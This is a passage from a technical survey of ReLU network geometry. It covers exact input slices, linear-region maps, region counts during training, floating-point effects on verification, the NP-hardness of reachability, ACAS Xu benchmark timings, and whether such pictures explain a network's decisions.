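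The number of units is a poor guide to the number of polygons. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the one with nine layers of 200 units has five times as many polygons as the one with six layers of 500, although it has fewer units in total. The comparison uses only one plane per dataset, so the ranking might differ on another plane.

The other colours in the triangle may not all be mistakes. Close to a corner, the image is almost identical to a real five, so a different answer is clearly an error. A blend from the middle is a faint overlay of three sets of pen strokes and may not look like a five or any other digit, so someone would have to look at it and decide what the right answer is.

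A better slice can avoid this problem. In another repair experiment, Sotoudeh and colleagues considered the line from a clear digit to the same digit in fog. Every point on that line is the digit with some amount of fog, so its correct answer is known.

### Inputs that are not on the slice

An ACAS Xu slice fixes three of the five inputs. Covering every combination of ten values for each fixed input would require 1,000 slices for one network and 45,000 for all 45 networks. At about 0.1 seconds per slice, computing them all would take only 75 minutes. The slices would be exact in two dimensions but only sample the other three, so they would miss headings and speeds between the chosen values. For 784-pixel images, a slice leaves 782 dimensions unexamined.

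A slice can miss an entire class even when it leaves out only one dimension. In the worked network, class 1 holds 21% of the square, but every input on the line x₂ = 0 from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1 belongs to class 2. Someone who saw only this line might conclude that the network always chooses class 2. The boundary never touches the line, although it is only 0.25 away from the input (0.5, 0).

A slice can overstate safety margins. The nearest boundary point on the plane is never closer than the nearest one in the full input space, and it can be much further away. An image in the middle of a large single-coloured area may still have a misclassified neighbour just off the plane. Projections have the opposite effect, since they can only shorten distances.

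Every point on a slice is a real input, so one violation there is enough to show that a rule fails, but checking a slice cannot prove that the rule holds throughout a five-dimensional box. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using exact lines as a quick search for violations before starting a slower program, such as Reluplex, that covers the whole box.

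## Linear regions and what their pattern shows

A map of linear regions shows every line along which a unit switches on or off, even where the network's choice stays the same, whereas a decision boundary shows only where the choice changes. In the worked network with two hidden units, the decision boundary crosses only the right and top quarters of the square. The map also shows the diagonal between the left and bottom quarters, although the network chooses class 2 on both sides of it. In the left quarter both scores are constant, while in the bottom quarter the second score rises towards the lower right corner.

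Some of these lines do not mark a change of slope, which the definition of a linear region allows. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) assume that the slope always changes when a single unit switches, and they call this true for all but a negligible set of weights. That claim is too strong. If the worked network passed h₁ and h₂ to just one further unit, ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1), that unit would always be off, even after small changes to the weights. The output would then be constant, but the two diagonals would still appear on the map. Patel and Montúfar's formulas deal with such cases by counting a unit only where a chain of active units connects it to the output.

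### Straight lines, bent lines and neighbours

Units in the first layer draw straight lines across the whole map, and units in later layers draw lines that bend. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with three first-layer units and one second-layer unit. The three straight lines divide the plane into a triangle and six outer regions. The second-layer unit's line forms a closed ring around the triangle, with one straight segment in each outer region and a bend wherever it crosses a first-layer line. It cuts each of the six outer regions in two, so the map has 13 regions. A bend or a closed loop therefore shows that a line comes from a later layer. A later unit's line can also have several separate parts.

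Gaines and Bi prove that, except for special choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs. The width and depth of the network do not affect this limit. For an ACAS Xu network the limit is ten, although 300 inequalities describe each region. This helps explain why Vincent and Schwager's program, which moves from region to region, can discard most of the inequalities it starts with.

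They also listed every region of some small trained networks. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average, and each region had an average of 9.80 neighbours. They estimated that the shortest route between the two regions farthest apart crossed about 71 walls. Their theoretical limit on that number for a network of this shape is 17⁴, or 83,521.

### How SplineCam draws the map

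SyReNN, the program described in the previous section, cuts polygons one at a time along one unit's line. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) takes all the lines of a layer that cross a polygon and processes them together.

1. Inside the polygon, compute the straight line along which each unit of the next layer switches.
2. Find every point where the lines cross each other or the polygon's outline.
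3. Sort the points along each line and join neighbouring points with edges.
4. Choose an edge on the outline and find the shortest route between its two ends along the other edges. The edge and the route enclose one new region.
5. Continue from the edges of that route, using each inner edge twice, once for the region on either side.

The first three steps suit a GPU, while the search in the last two runs on a CPU. Humayun and colleagues describe the method as provably exact but call the search "heuristic". A program could check the result with little computation, because the areas of the new regions must add up to the area of the polygon.

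SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,569 regions on a slice for a network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units. It takes much longer per region on deep image classifiers, needing about 7 minutes to find 1,000 regions on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. The pictures show simplified VGG networks, in which Humayun and colleagues replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, with average pooling and strided convolutions.

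### Who was first

Sotoudeh and Thakur published exact slices in 2019. Humayun and colleagues do not cite them in the SplineCam paper, and call SplineCam the first provably exact method for computing a network's regions and decision boundary over a chosen area. SplineCam's new contributions in 2023 were the procedure above, its use on networks as large as VGG16, and systematic measurement of the regions' number, size and shape.

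Two programs from 2020, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Vincent and Schwager, could list all of a network's linear regions in a box, with their exact shapes. In September 2025, Joyce and Verschelde wrote in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* that they believed their experiment was the first to capture all of a network's linear regions with exact boundaries. Their new contribution is a set of formulas that turn any activation pattern into inequalities when the network has skip connections, which add the output of one layer to the input of a later one. SplineCam could already handle skip connections, but only on a two-dimensional slice.

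Gaines and Bi claim only to be the first to bound both the average number of neighbours and the length of the routes between regions. They acknowledge an earlier bound on neighbours by Fan and colleagues, which needed extra assumptions such as a network without biases.

### Surfaces and image classifiers

Some networks represent a shape by taking a position as input and returning its distance from the surface, with a negative sign on one side. The surface is where the output is zero. Humayun and colleagues converted one picture into black and white at two brightness thresholds, which gave a simple outline and a convoluted one. They trained one network on each outline, both with six layers of 256 units. The map of linear regions was visibly finer for the network trained on the convoluted outline.

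They also trained a network of this size on the Stanford Bunny, a standard three-dimensional test shape, and drew three slices through it. Many units in the later layers switched close to the surface. Some crowding there is unavoidable. Like a decision boundary, this surface bends only where regions meet, so a smooth curve needs many short pieces.

For image classifiers, they compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters at many positions in the image. They used the same slice for both networks in each pair.

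| Images | Network | Parameters | Regions | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 44,860 | 318 | 0.000314 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 39,780 | 8,814 | 0.0000113 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 44,860 | 1,364 | 0.000499 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 39,780 | 28,222 | 0.0000354 |

The convolutional networks had more than 20 times as many regions, with slightly fewer parameters. However, each filter has a separate ReLU at every position, so a convolutional network can have far more units than its parameter count suggests. The comparison would be different with equal numbers of units. The regions averaged four corners in all four cases, but this is close to Gaines and Bi's limit for any map in two dimensions, so we can learn little about these networks from it.

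If two maps cover the same area, the number of regions times their average area should be the same for both. For MNIST, this product is about 0.10 in both cases. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it is 0.68 for one network and 1.00 for the other. Either one of the figures is wrong or the areas differed, but neither explanation would account for a twentyfold gap.

Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice may be enough to describe the regions around an image. They drew 20 slices at random angles through each of five images and found that the average region area varied much less between slices than the areas of individual regions varied within one slice. But averages over many regions vary less than single regions anyway, so a better test would compare the variation between slices with the average area.

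### Counts during training

The clearest counts during training come from networks with two inputs, where the map covers the whole input square. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with three hidden layers on two standard toy datasets of 1,000 points each, one with two interlocking crescents ("moons") and the other with five classes in nested rings. They counted every region in the square before training and at intervals over 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

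| Data | Units per layer | Regions before training | Regions after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 16 | 206 | 467 |
| Moons | 32 | 1,151 | 1,725 |
| Moons | 64 | 4,112 | 7,082 |
| Rings | 16 | 207 | 436 |
| Rings | 32 | 1,154 | 2,505 |
| Rings | 64 | 4,113 | 8,579 |

All six counts rose, but not steadily. The smallest network on the moons data, for example, dropped to 198 regions after two epochs. The maps show the regions rearranging as the decision boundary starts to follow the crescents.

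Qi and colleagues then replaced the toy data with random points and random labels. Such data has no rule to learn, so a network can fit it only by memorising the points. Their networks had three layers of 32 units, and they treated more points as a harder task. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Random points | Before training | 100 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
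| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the fall in the number of regions in the lower rows "expressivity saturation". The count first rises between 200 and 500 points, so a harder task does not always produce fewer regions. With 10,000 points, the network also fails to form a useful decision boundary.

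An epoch with more points contains more training steps, which could distort the comparison. At 32 points per step, 50,000 epochs on 200 points take about 350,000 steps, while 1,000 epochs on 10,000 points take about 313,000. The counts at those stages are 2,436 and 44, so the number of steps does not explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is that the network does not learn to separate the points. It has fewer than 3,000 weights and biases, so it has little chance of memorising 10,000 random labels. It can still keep its error low by giving nearly the same scores everywhere, which takes very few regions. If so, the fall is the result of a task that is impossible for the network, and a difficult task with a real pattern might instead increase the number of regions, as the convoluted outline did.

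The size of the fall also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with the usual set-up and 962 with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser. Qi and colleagues count both as collapsed, although 962 is only 16% below the starting value. The number of regions also fell in a network with a skip connection, to 115 with 10,000 points.

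### Repeated patterns and folding

A few units can produce many boundaries between linear regions because a layer can fold its input. For example, two ReLUs can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which folds the number line at zero by sending x and −x to the same value. A later unit that switches at |x| = 1 therefore adds two boundaries, at −1 and 1. After a second fold, a unit that switches at ||x| − 2| = 1 adds four, at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Montúfar and colleagues used this idea in 2014 to explain how deep networks can have so many regions.

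Joyce and Verschelde believe they saw folding in a trained network. It had two inputs, no skip connections and five hidden layers of five units, and they trained it to compute

sin(cos(x/2)) · sin(cos(y/2))

for x and y between −10 and 10. The map contained nine similar radial patterns. Since no layer had more than five units, they suggest that the early layers folded the square and the later layers then drew the same pattern in several places.

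The nine patterns could also come from the function itself. In this range cos(x/2) reaches 1 or −1 at three values of x (0 and about ±6.28), and the same is true for y. The function therefore has nine peaks and valleys, and any network that fits it well has to bend around each of them. This network may still do that by folding, but the repetition alone cannot establish it. Colouring the map by unit would test this directly, by showing whether one late unit draws a line in several of the nine patterns.

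Humayun and colleagues made this kind of picture for a small network that reproduces an image. Before the first layer, they passed the horizontal and vertical positions through zigzag versions of sine and cosine waves, which fold the image repeatedly. They highlighted one unit from each layer, and the lines of some units repeated across the image. In that network the repetition did come from folding, which was built into the design.

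Skip connections also increase the number of regions, even before training. Joyce and Verschelde compared 50 random networks with skip connections to 50 without. Networks with six layers of five units averaged 206.8 regions with skip connections and 117.7 without. For three layers of four units, the averages were 52.3 and 42.4. Joyce and Verschelde suggest that a later layer's lines cross more of the existing regions when that layer also receives the output of an earlier one.

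### Counting from a grid

A simpler way to count regions is to run the network on a grid of points and count the different activation patterns. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) did this in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, using networks trained on the moons data, to compare training on labels with self-supervised training. In self-supervised training, a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same example. Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different examples apart, while self-distillation methods do not.

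Muthivhi and van Zyl used a grid of points to count 9,232 regions for an ordinary classifier, 4,354 for a self-supervised contrastive network and 3,602 for a self-distillation network. A grid count can be too low but not too high, because it misses regions that fit between the points, while two points with different patterns always lie in different regions. The paper does not report the grid spacing, so it is hard to estimate how many regions were missed. Small and narrow regions are the easiest to miss, and the classifier had the smallest regions on average, so the true gap between it and the other two networks may be larger. A grid also leaves the exact edges of the regions uncertain, which affects measurements of area and shape.

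A dense grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A grid with 100 points along each side has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in five.

In their image experiments, Muthivhi and van Zyl used SplineCam on a plane through three images from different classes, and again found fewer regions with self-supervised training. On MNIST, the classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. Comparing networks of similar accuracy is fairer and narrows the gap, but a supervised contrastive network still had about 7,200 regions when its accuracy was 83.7%.

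They conclude that region counts can indicate how good a network's internal representation is, but their own results are mixed. MoCo, another contrastive method, had twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST but only 66.4% accuracy, and BYOL, a self-distillation method, had fewer regions than SimCLR and 67.7% accuracy.

The count was more useful as a warning of failure. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that prevents a self-distillation network from giving the same output for every image. After about 150 training steps, only 5% of the original regions remained. The spread of the network's outputs, a standard measure, did not begin to decline steadily until step 400.

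### What a dense patch means

Researchers disagree about whether many small regions are a good sign. Humayun and colleagues compared VGG11 networks trained with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They found more regions surrounding 90 test images in the network trained with augmentation, and took this as a sign of better generalisation. Muthivhi and van Zyl describe having fewer regions as desirable. Patel and Montúfar report evidence that the number of regions near the data drops late in training, as networks become less prone to errors caused by small changes to the input.

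A dense patch can also suggest memorisation. Humayun and colleagues found very small regions around some MNIST training images but not around test images, and thought the network might have memorised those examples. The comparison with test images matters because it is common for an image to have a region to itself. Joyce and Verschelde trained networks with three layers of 32 units on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. On average, only about seven of the 10,000 test images shared a region with any of the 50,000 training images.

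Joyce and Verschelde's own example of overfitting is less convincing. They trained a network on sin(tan(x/2)) · sin(tan(y/2)), which oscillates faster and faster near certain lines, and saw clusters of tiny regions near the centre of the map. They interpreted these clusters as the network fitting noise, but the data contained no noise. With 141 weights and biases and about 40,000 training points, the network was probably too small to fit the function.

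Regions can crowd together even where there is no data. Humayun and colleagues trained a network on an image with a section cut out, and many units switched inside the missing section. The network filled the gap with a smooth surface, and the extra boundaries between regions let that surface curve.

Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data have more neighbours than average, which might suggest that training adds detail around the data. Region size could also explain the result, because a data point is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one, and large regions tend to have more sides. Repeating the measurement on the same points in an untrained network would help to separate the two explanations.

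Finally, a dense patch may mean almost nothing, because every line on the map looks the same, however little the slope changes there. If someone added 100 first-layer units to the worked network and multiplied each one's output by a millionth, the map could gain 100 lines and thousands of regions, while the outputs would barely change. According to Qi and colleagues, Gamba and colleagues argued in 2022 that the density of regions can be a poor measure of how non-linear a network is, and Zhang and Wu found in 2020 that different training techniques can produce very different regions at similar accuracy.

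Patel and Montúfar propose a measure called "local complexity", which depends less on the exact position of each line. They add small random shifts to the biases and compute the average amount of region boundary close to each data point, counting only boundaries from units that can affect the output there. They prove that local complexity limits how much the network's output can vary around the data. A low value therefore guarantees a fairly steady output, but the output may also be steady when the value is high, because the slope may hardly change across the extra boundaries. A map could show the change in slope across each line by making the line's thickness proportional to it.

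## What exactness covers, and what it costs

A computed output set is exact if it contains every output that the network can produce from the input set X, and nothing else. The definition assumes a fixed network, a stated X, and real-number arithmetic without rounding.

A network can be inaccurate even when its reachable set is computed exactly. The ACAS Xu networks only approximate their original table of scores, and an exact set reproduces their errors. An exact set also covers only the inputs in X. The output set for the Property 3 box, where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, contains no information about an intruder at 2,000 feet.

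Real computers do not meet the condition on arithmetic because they round numbers. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that a verification tool's guarantees may hold only for an idealised program that uses real numbers, and that the tool must then make this limit explicit.

### What rounding changes

Single precision, a common number format, keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both. Each unit in a network adds many products, so its value can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them.

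A contrived network with one hidden unit shows how much rounding can change the output set. It computes y = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ for x between −1 and 1. In real arithmetic y equals x, so the exact output set is the whole interval from −1 to 1. In single precision, with rounding to the nearest number, x + 2²⁴ becomes either 2²⁴ or 2²⁴ − 1, so the network has only two outputs when it runs, 0 and −1.

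No ordinary network needs a bias of nearly 17 million, and the usual errors are far smaller. The ReLU is continuous, so a unit that wrongly switches on or off near zero changes its own output only slightly, and the difference would be invisible in most printed figures.

A safety claim can depend on floating-point error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's claims about a trained network's robustness. A complete verifier is one that can settle every case given enough time. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

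If an engineer can bound the total rounding error by some ε, they can simply enlarge the exact set by ε in every direction. The larger set is no longer exact, but it contains every output of the running network, so a rule that holds for this set also holds in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the ideal, full-precision network is the wrong target for verification, because people use the deployed one.

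### Checking the calculation with fractions

The program that computes the output set also rounds numbers, so it might wrongly classify a very thin piece as empty and drop it. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that programs export a certificate that a separate checker can verify with exact fractions each time they classify a piece as empty.

The worked network with two hidden units provides a small example. In the left quarter of its input square, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Suppose the program decides that no input there has x₁ ≥ 1/10, a condition that can also be written as −x₁ ≤ −1/10. Adding the first two inequalities and twice the third gives

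0 ≤ −1/5,

which is impossible, so the decision was correct. The certificate consists of the three multipliers 1, 1 and 2. For a general list of inequalities Av ≤ b, it is a list y of nonnegative fractions with yA = 0 and y · b < 0.

A second type of certificate proves a bound. For example, adding half of the first inequality to half of the second gives x₁ ≤ 0. A program can use such a bound to show that a unit never switches on within a piece.

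The solver can find the multipliers with ordinary rounded arithmetic, because the checker rejects the certificate if rounding has made them invalid. The certificates can also be short. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction between inequalities in d variables needs at most d + 1 of those inequalities. For a piece of an ACAS Xu input box, that means at most six inequalities out of as many as 310.

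To certify a whole output set, a program would need a certificate for every branch it discards. These certificates would remove doubt about the program's rounding but not about rounding in the deployed network, because Gokavarapu also models the network in real arithmetic.

### Networks that are not piecewise linear

The same cutting approach gives exact polytope pictures for piecewise linear functions other than the ReLU. Huchette and colleagues list examples including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, and max pooling, which requires cuts where two incoming values are equal. Smooth activation functions such as tanh and the logistic function have no straight pieces, so a network that uses them generally has a curved output set.

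Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is also curved. It replaces each score s by eˢ and divides by the total. As t runs from 0 to 1, the scores (0, t, 2t) trace a straight segment, but their probabilities trace the curve p₂² = p₁p₃. The curvature causes little trouble when softmax is the last step of a classifier, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. A program can therefore draw the scores before softmax and find the same decision boundary.

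Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use softmax in their attention layers, and everything after it depends on its output. Attention also multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. Transformers commonly use layer normalisation too, which subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides by their spread. In its basic form, it puts any list of three values on a circle, so a straight segment of inputs normally becomes an arc.

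The output set of a standard transformer is generally not a finite union of polytopes. If a block inside it uses only ReLUs, a program could still draw that block's exact output set for a chosen polytope of inputs, but the inputs that actually reach the block would generally form a curved set.

For smooth networks, a program can instead draw a simpler set that surrounds the true one. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, do this for tanh. They generate quadratic inequalities from sample points on the curve, then prove that these hold for all incoming values from −20 to 20. They applied the result to a controller with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, and four outputs. For each of two plots, they computed how far the outputs can extend in 180 directions, which gives a polygon with up to 180 sides. The two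 plots took 28.5 seconds in total. The polygons are convex, so they fill in any notch or hole in the true set.

### Why the problem is hard

The output set of a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ pieces, but a safety check doesn't need them all because it only has to determine whether any input in a given set leads to an output in another. This reachability problem is NP-complete when both sets are defined by linear inequalities.

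If a problem is NP-complete, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses an activation pattern as the proposed solution, because writing down an input might take too many digits. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them.

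One can prove that the problem is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) does this with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and a single output.

1. Represent each statement by an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
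2. For each input x, add |x − ½| to the output. Two ReLUs can compute this. The total reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.
3. For each clause, subtract a penalty. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.

The output can equal n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. The output set for the whole input box is just an interval, but finding its upper end is as hard as solving the puzzle.

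The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without non-linear activation functions the question becomes a linear program. It is also solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, because that limits the number of activation patterns to try.

The proof needs a network with one input for every statement in the puzzle, so it does not show that a trained network with a few inputs is hard to analyse. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line, and N lines divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 parts. For 500 units that is at most 125,251 parts, compared with more than 10¹⁵⁰ conceivable on/off patterns.

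### Run times and polytope counts

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested their face-lattice program on networks of this size and on some deeper ones, which join a controller and a model of the system it controls over several time steps. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of ten hours per task. The Marabou column is for a version that splits the input box among several processors.

| Inputs | Layers | ReLUs | Output polytopes | Face lattice | Marabou | NNV |
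|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 25 | 36 | 635 |
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 8 | 15 | 53 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 803 | 157 | unfinished |
| 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 | unfinished | 1,824 |
| 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 | unfinished | 1,690 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 | unfinished | unfinished |
| 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 | unfinished | unfinished |

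The longest computation took 5.6 hours, for a network with 3,057 units. The largest network, with 3,822 units, had only about half as many polytopes. The first three counts are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues began by cutting the input range into 1,024 equal parts, and the cuts also split linear regions. The second row has only about four polytopes per part, so the cuts may account for much of its total.

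They also ran Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The next table gives each program's total time in seconds for each property, and the number of networks it failed to finish within the limit of five hours per network. Reluplex and the standard version of Marabou used one processor, while the other programs used eight.

| Program | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
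| Reluplex | over 462,208 (17 unfinished) | over 153,292 (2 unfinished) | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | over 335,933 (7 unfinished) | over 160,024 (3 unfinished) | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divided input | 99,754 | over 89,294 (2 unfinished) | over 56,322 (1 unfinished) | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| NNV, exact | over 711,271 (31 unfinished) | over 370 (31 unfinished) | 7,457 | 1,157 |
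| Face lattice | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

The face-lattice program took only 255 seconds on Property 2 because it reused the output sets from Property 1, which has the same input box, and only had to check them against a different rule, while ReluVal started again. For the two properties together, ReluVal took 28,486 seconds and the face-lattice program took 31,567. ReluVal was also slightly faster over all four properties, at 29,301 seconds against 32,374. However, the face-lattice program also produced the complete output sets, which can be used to answer further questions about the same boxes.

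Bak and colleagues reduced the time for exact analysis further in the same year, without reducing the number of pieces. Their program carries a sample point along with each piece. If a unit's value is positive at that point, the program only has to check whether it can also be negative, which takes one linear program instead of two. The program also keeps a zonotope around each piece, and skips the linear programs if the zonotope shows that the unit cannot switch. With these changes it settled about 145 of the 180 combinations of network and property within ten minutes each. After further changes, and with 12 parallel threads on a laptop, it settled all 180.

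For Property 9 on network N₃,₃, this program and *NNV* both explored 338,600 pieces, but this program took 88 seconds and *NNV* took 12,576. The input set for Property 7 is the entire input space, and the program explored hundreds of millions of pieces on N₁,₉ before it found a violation after 99 minutes. A full output set for that input space would contain more pieces still.

Gaines and Bi's 64-unit networks from 2026 averaged over ten times as many linear regions as the 3,057-unit network had output polytopes.

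### Replacing a ReLU with a triangle

An over-approximation avoids the cuts by allowing each unit some outputs that it cannot really produce. Suppose the value s entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of its output z consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains both is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

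z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

In the worked network, each hidden unit's input lies between −2 and 2, so the last inequality becomes z ≤ (s + 2)/2. For s = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 1. Replacing both units with triangles enlarges the output set from a triangle of area 2 to a pentagon of area 3.5 with corners (0, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, 1.5), (1, 2.5) and (0, 2.5).

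Suppose an output is unsafe if y₁ ≥ 1.8 and y₂ ≥ 2.3. This zone does not touch the pentagon, so the plot proves the network is safe. If the thresholds are 1.2 and 1.7 instead, the zone overlaps the pentagon but not the true triangle. The network is still safe, but the plot cannot prove it. No real outputs lie outside an over-approximation, but some areas inside it may also contain none.

The extra area can grow as later layers add more triangles. *NNV*'s approximate method, which never splits the set, settled only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu cases that Bak and colleagues tried. It saved little time on those 68 because exact analysis was already fast. The largest difference was 1.2 seconds versus 3.1 seconds.

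### Newer over-approximations on ACAS Xu

A May 2026 comparison by Khalife and colleagues shows how much over-approximations still differ. For the Property 1 box, they computed an interval for each of the five scores and averaged each interval's width over the networks. The table shows the results for the first score, and the ratios for the other four are similar.

| Method | Average width | Relative to the narrowest | Average time |
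|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped units and tightened ranges | 93.1 | 1 | 258 s per bound, plus preparation |
| Grouped units | 128.2 | 1.4 | 239 s per bound |
| Separate units | 182.2 | 2.0 | 8.3 s per bound |
| NNV, approximate | 332.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 56 | 0.16 s per network |

The first three methods are the paper's own. They describe each ReLU exactly with the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(s − z) ≥ 0, which together force z to be either 0 or s. The solver then relaxes the problem and loses some of the relations between units. The second method restores part of this information by treating up to ten units as a group, and the first also computes tighter ranges from layer to layer. Of the other programs, α-CROWN bounds the outputs with adjustable linear functions, while CORA uses zonotopes.

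The comparison omits the exact widths, so it does not show how much slack remains in the narrowest intervals. Yang and colleagues' program had already computed exact sets for this box in an average of 696 seconds (under 12 minutes) per network. Bounding five scores above and below requires ten bounds, which take 43 minutes at 258 seconds each, not counting preparation. The computers were different, so these times are only roughly comparable, but on ACAS Xu the narrowest over-approximation may well take longer than the exact answer. The slower methods would be more useful for networks with too many pieces to list, provided their running time stays manageable.

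A rule such as Property 3 depends on how the scores compare, so widths alone cannot show whether it holds. For such rules, Khalife and colleagues bound the difference between two scores directly. If the bound is too loose, they split the input box and try again on each part. They verified Properties 1, 3 and 4 this way for all the networks those properties apply to. Splitting helps because fewer units can switch within a smaller box, and a unit that cannot switch needs no relaxation.

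### Treating only some units exactly

A program can also mix the two approaches by treating only the most important units exactly. In the worked network, treating the first hidden unit exactly and replacing the second with a triangle gives an output set of area 3. Replacing both units with triangles gives an area of 3.5, and the exact set has an area of 2.

The hybrid zonotope method of Zhang and Xu works this way when the user limits the number of switches. It ranks the units from all layers and time steps together by the area of their triangles, −lu/2. Zhang and Xu prove that raising the limit never makes the resulting set larger.

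They tested this on a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory between time steps. The network was trained to model and control two carts connected by springs and dampers. After five time steps, at most nine units could switch, so a limit of nine gave the exact set. A limit of two gave a visibly larger set. The test demonstrates the trade-off, but nine such units allow at most 512 patterns, few enough for a program to try them all.

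One weakness of the ranking is that a triangle's area measures the error at the unit, not at the output. A unit with a large triangle may have almost no influence on the output if later weights are small, while later weights may amplify a smaller error elsewhere. Zhang and Xu call the score a heuristic and note that other rankings can replace it. A poor ranking makes the set less accurate, but the set still contains every true output whichever units the program relaxes.

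## Whether these pictures explain a network

An exact picture of a network does not necessarily help anyone understand it. Whether it does depends on what an explanation should provide. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) reviews some of the answers that researchers in explainable AI have given. One is that an explanation should bring a person's expectations of a system into line with what the system does. Another is that it should account for the outcome and satisfy the listener, which largely means being short. People also tend to think in terms of causes, so they want to know why a system made one decision and not another.

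These ideas suggest three standards for an explanation. It should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, brief enough for a person to take in, and able to show what the network would have done with a different input. Researchers who study a network's internals add a fourth, that an explanation should describe the mechanism, including what the hidden units do and how they produce the output.

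| Picture | Faithful | Brief | Answers "what if" | Describes the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output set | yes, for the scores shown | usually | no, it leaves out the inputs | no |
| Preimage | yes | if it has few pieces | yes, for the chosen outputs | no |
| Decision boundary on a slice | yes, on the slice | usually | yes, for changes within the slice | only through its bends |
| Linear regions with their formulas | yes | one region can be, the whole map rarely is | yes | it shows where units switch, but not what they represent |

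All four do well on faithfulness, provided readers avoid the misreadings of projections and slices described earlier. The other standards are harder to meet.

### Exact weights for one decision

The best case for these pictures as explanations relies on linear regions. It has four premises:

1. For any input x, the network's scores equal Mx + d, and M and d depend only on the activation pattern.
2. The same formula holds for every input in the region, and the region's walls mark where it may stop applying.
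3. Anyone who has the formula and the walls can therefore calculate the effect of a change to the input without approximating anything.
4. A person who knows how much each input raised or lowered a score, and over what range this holds, has an explanation of the decision.

The first three premises are mathematical facts about ReLU networks. The fourth is a view about explanation, and most of the objections concern it.

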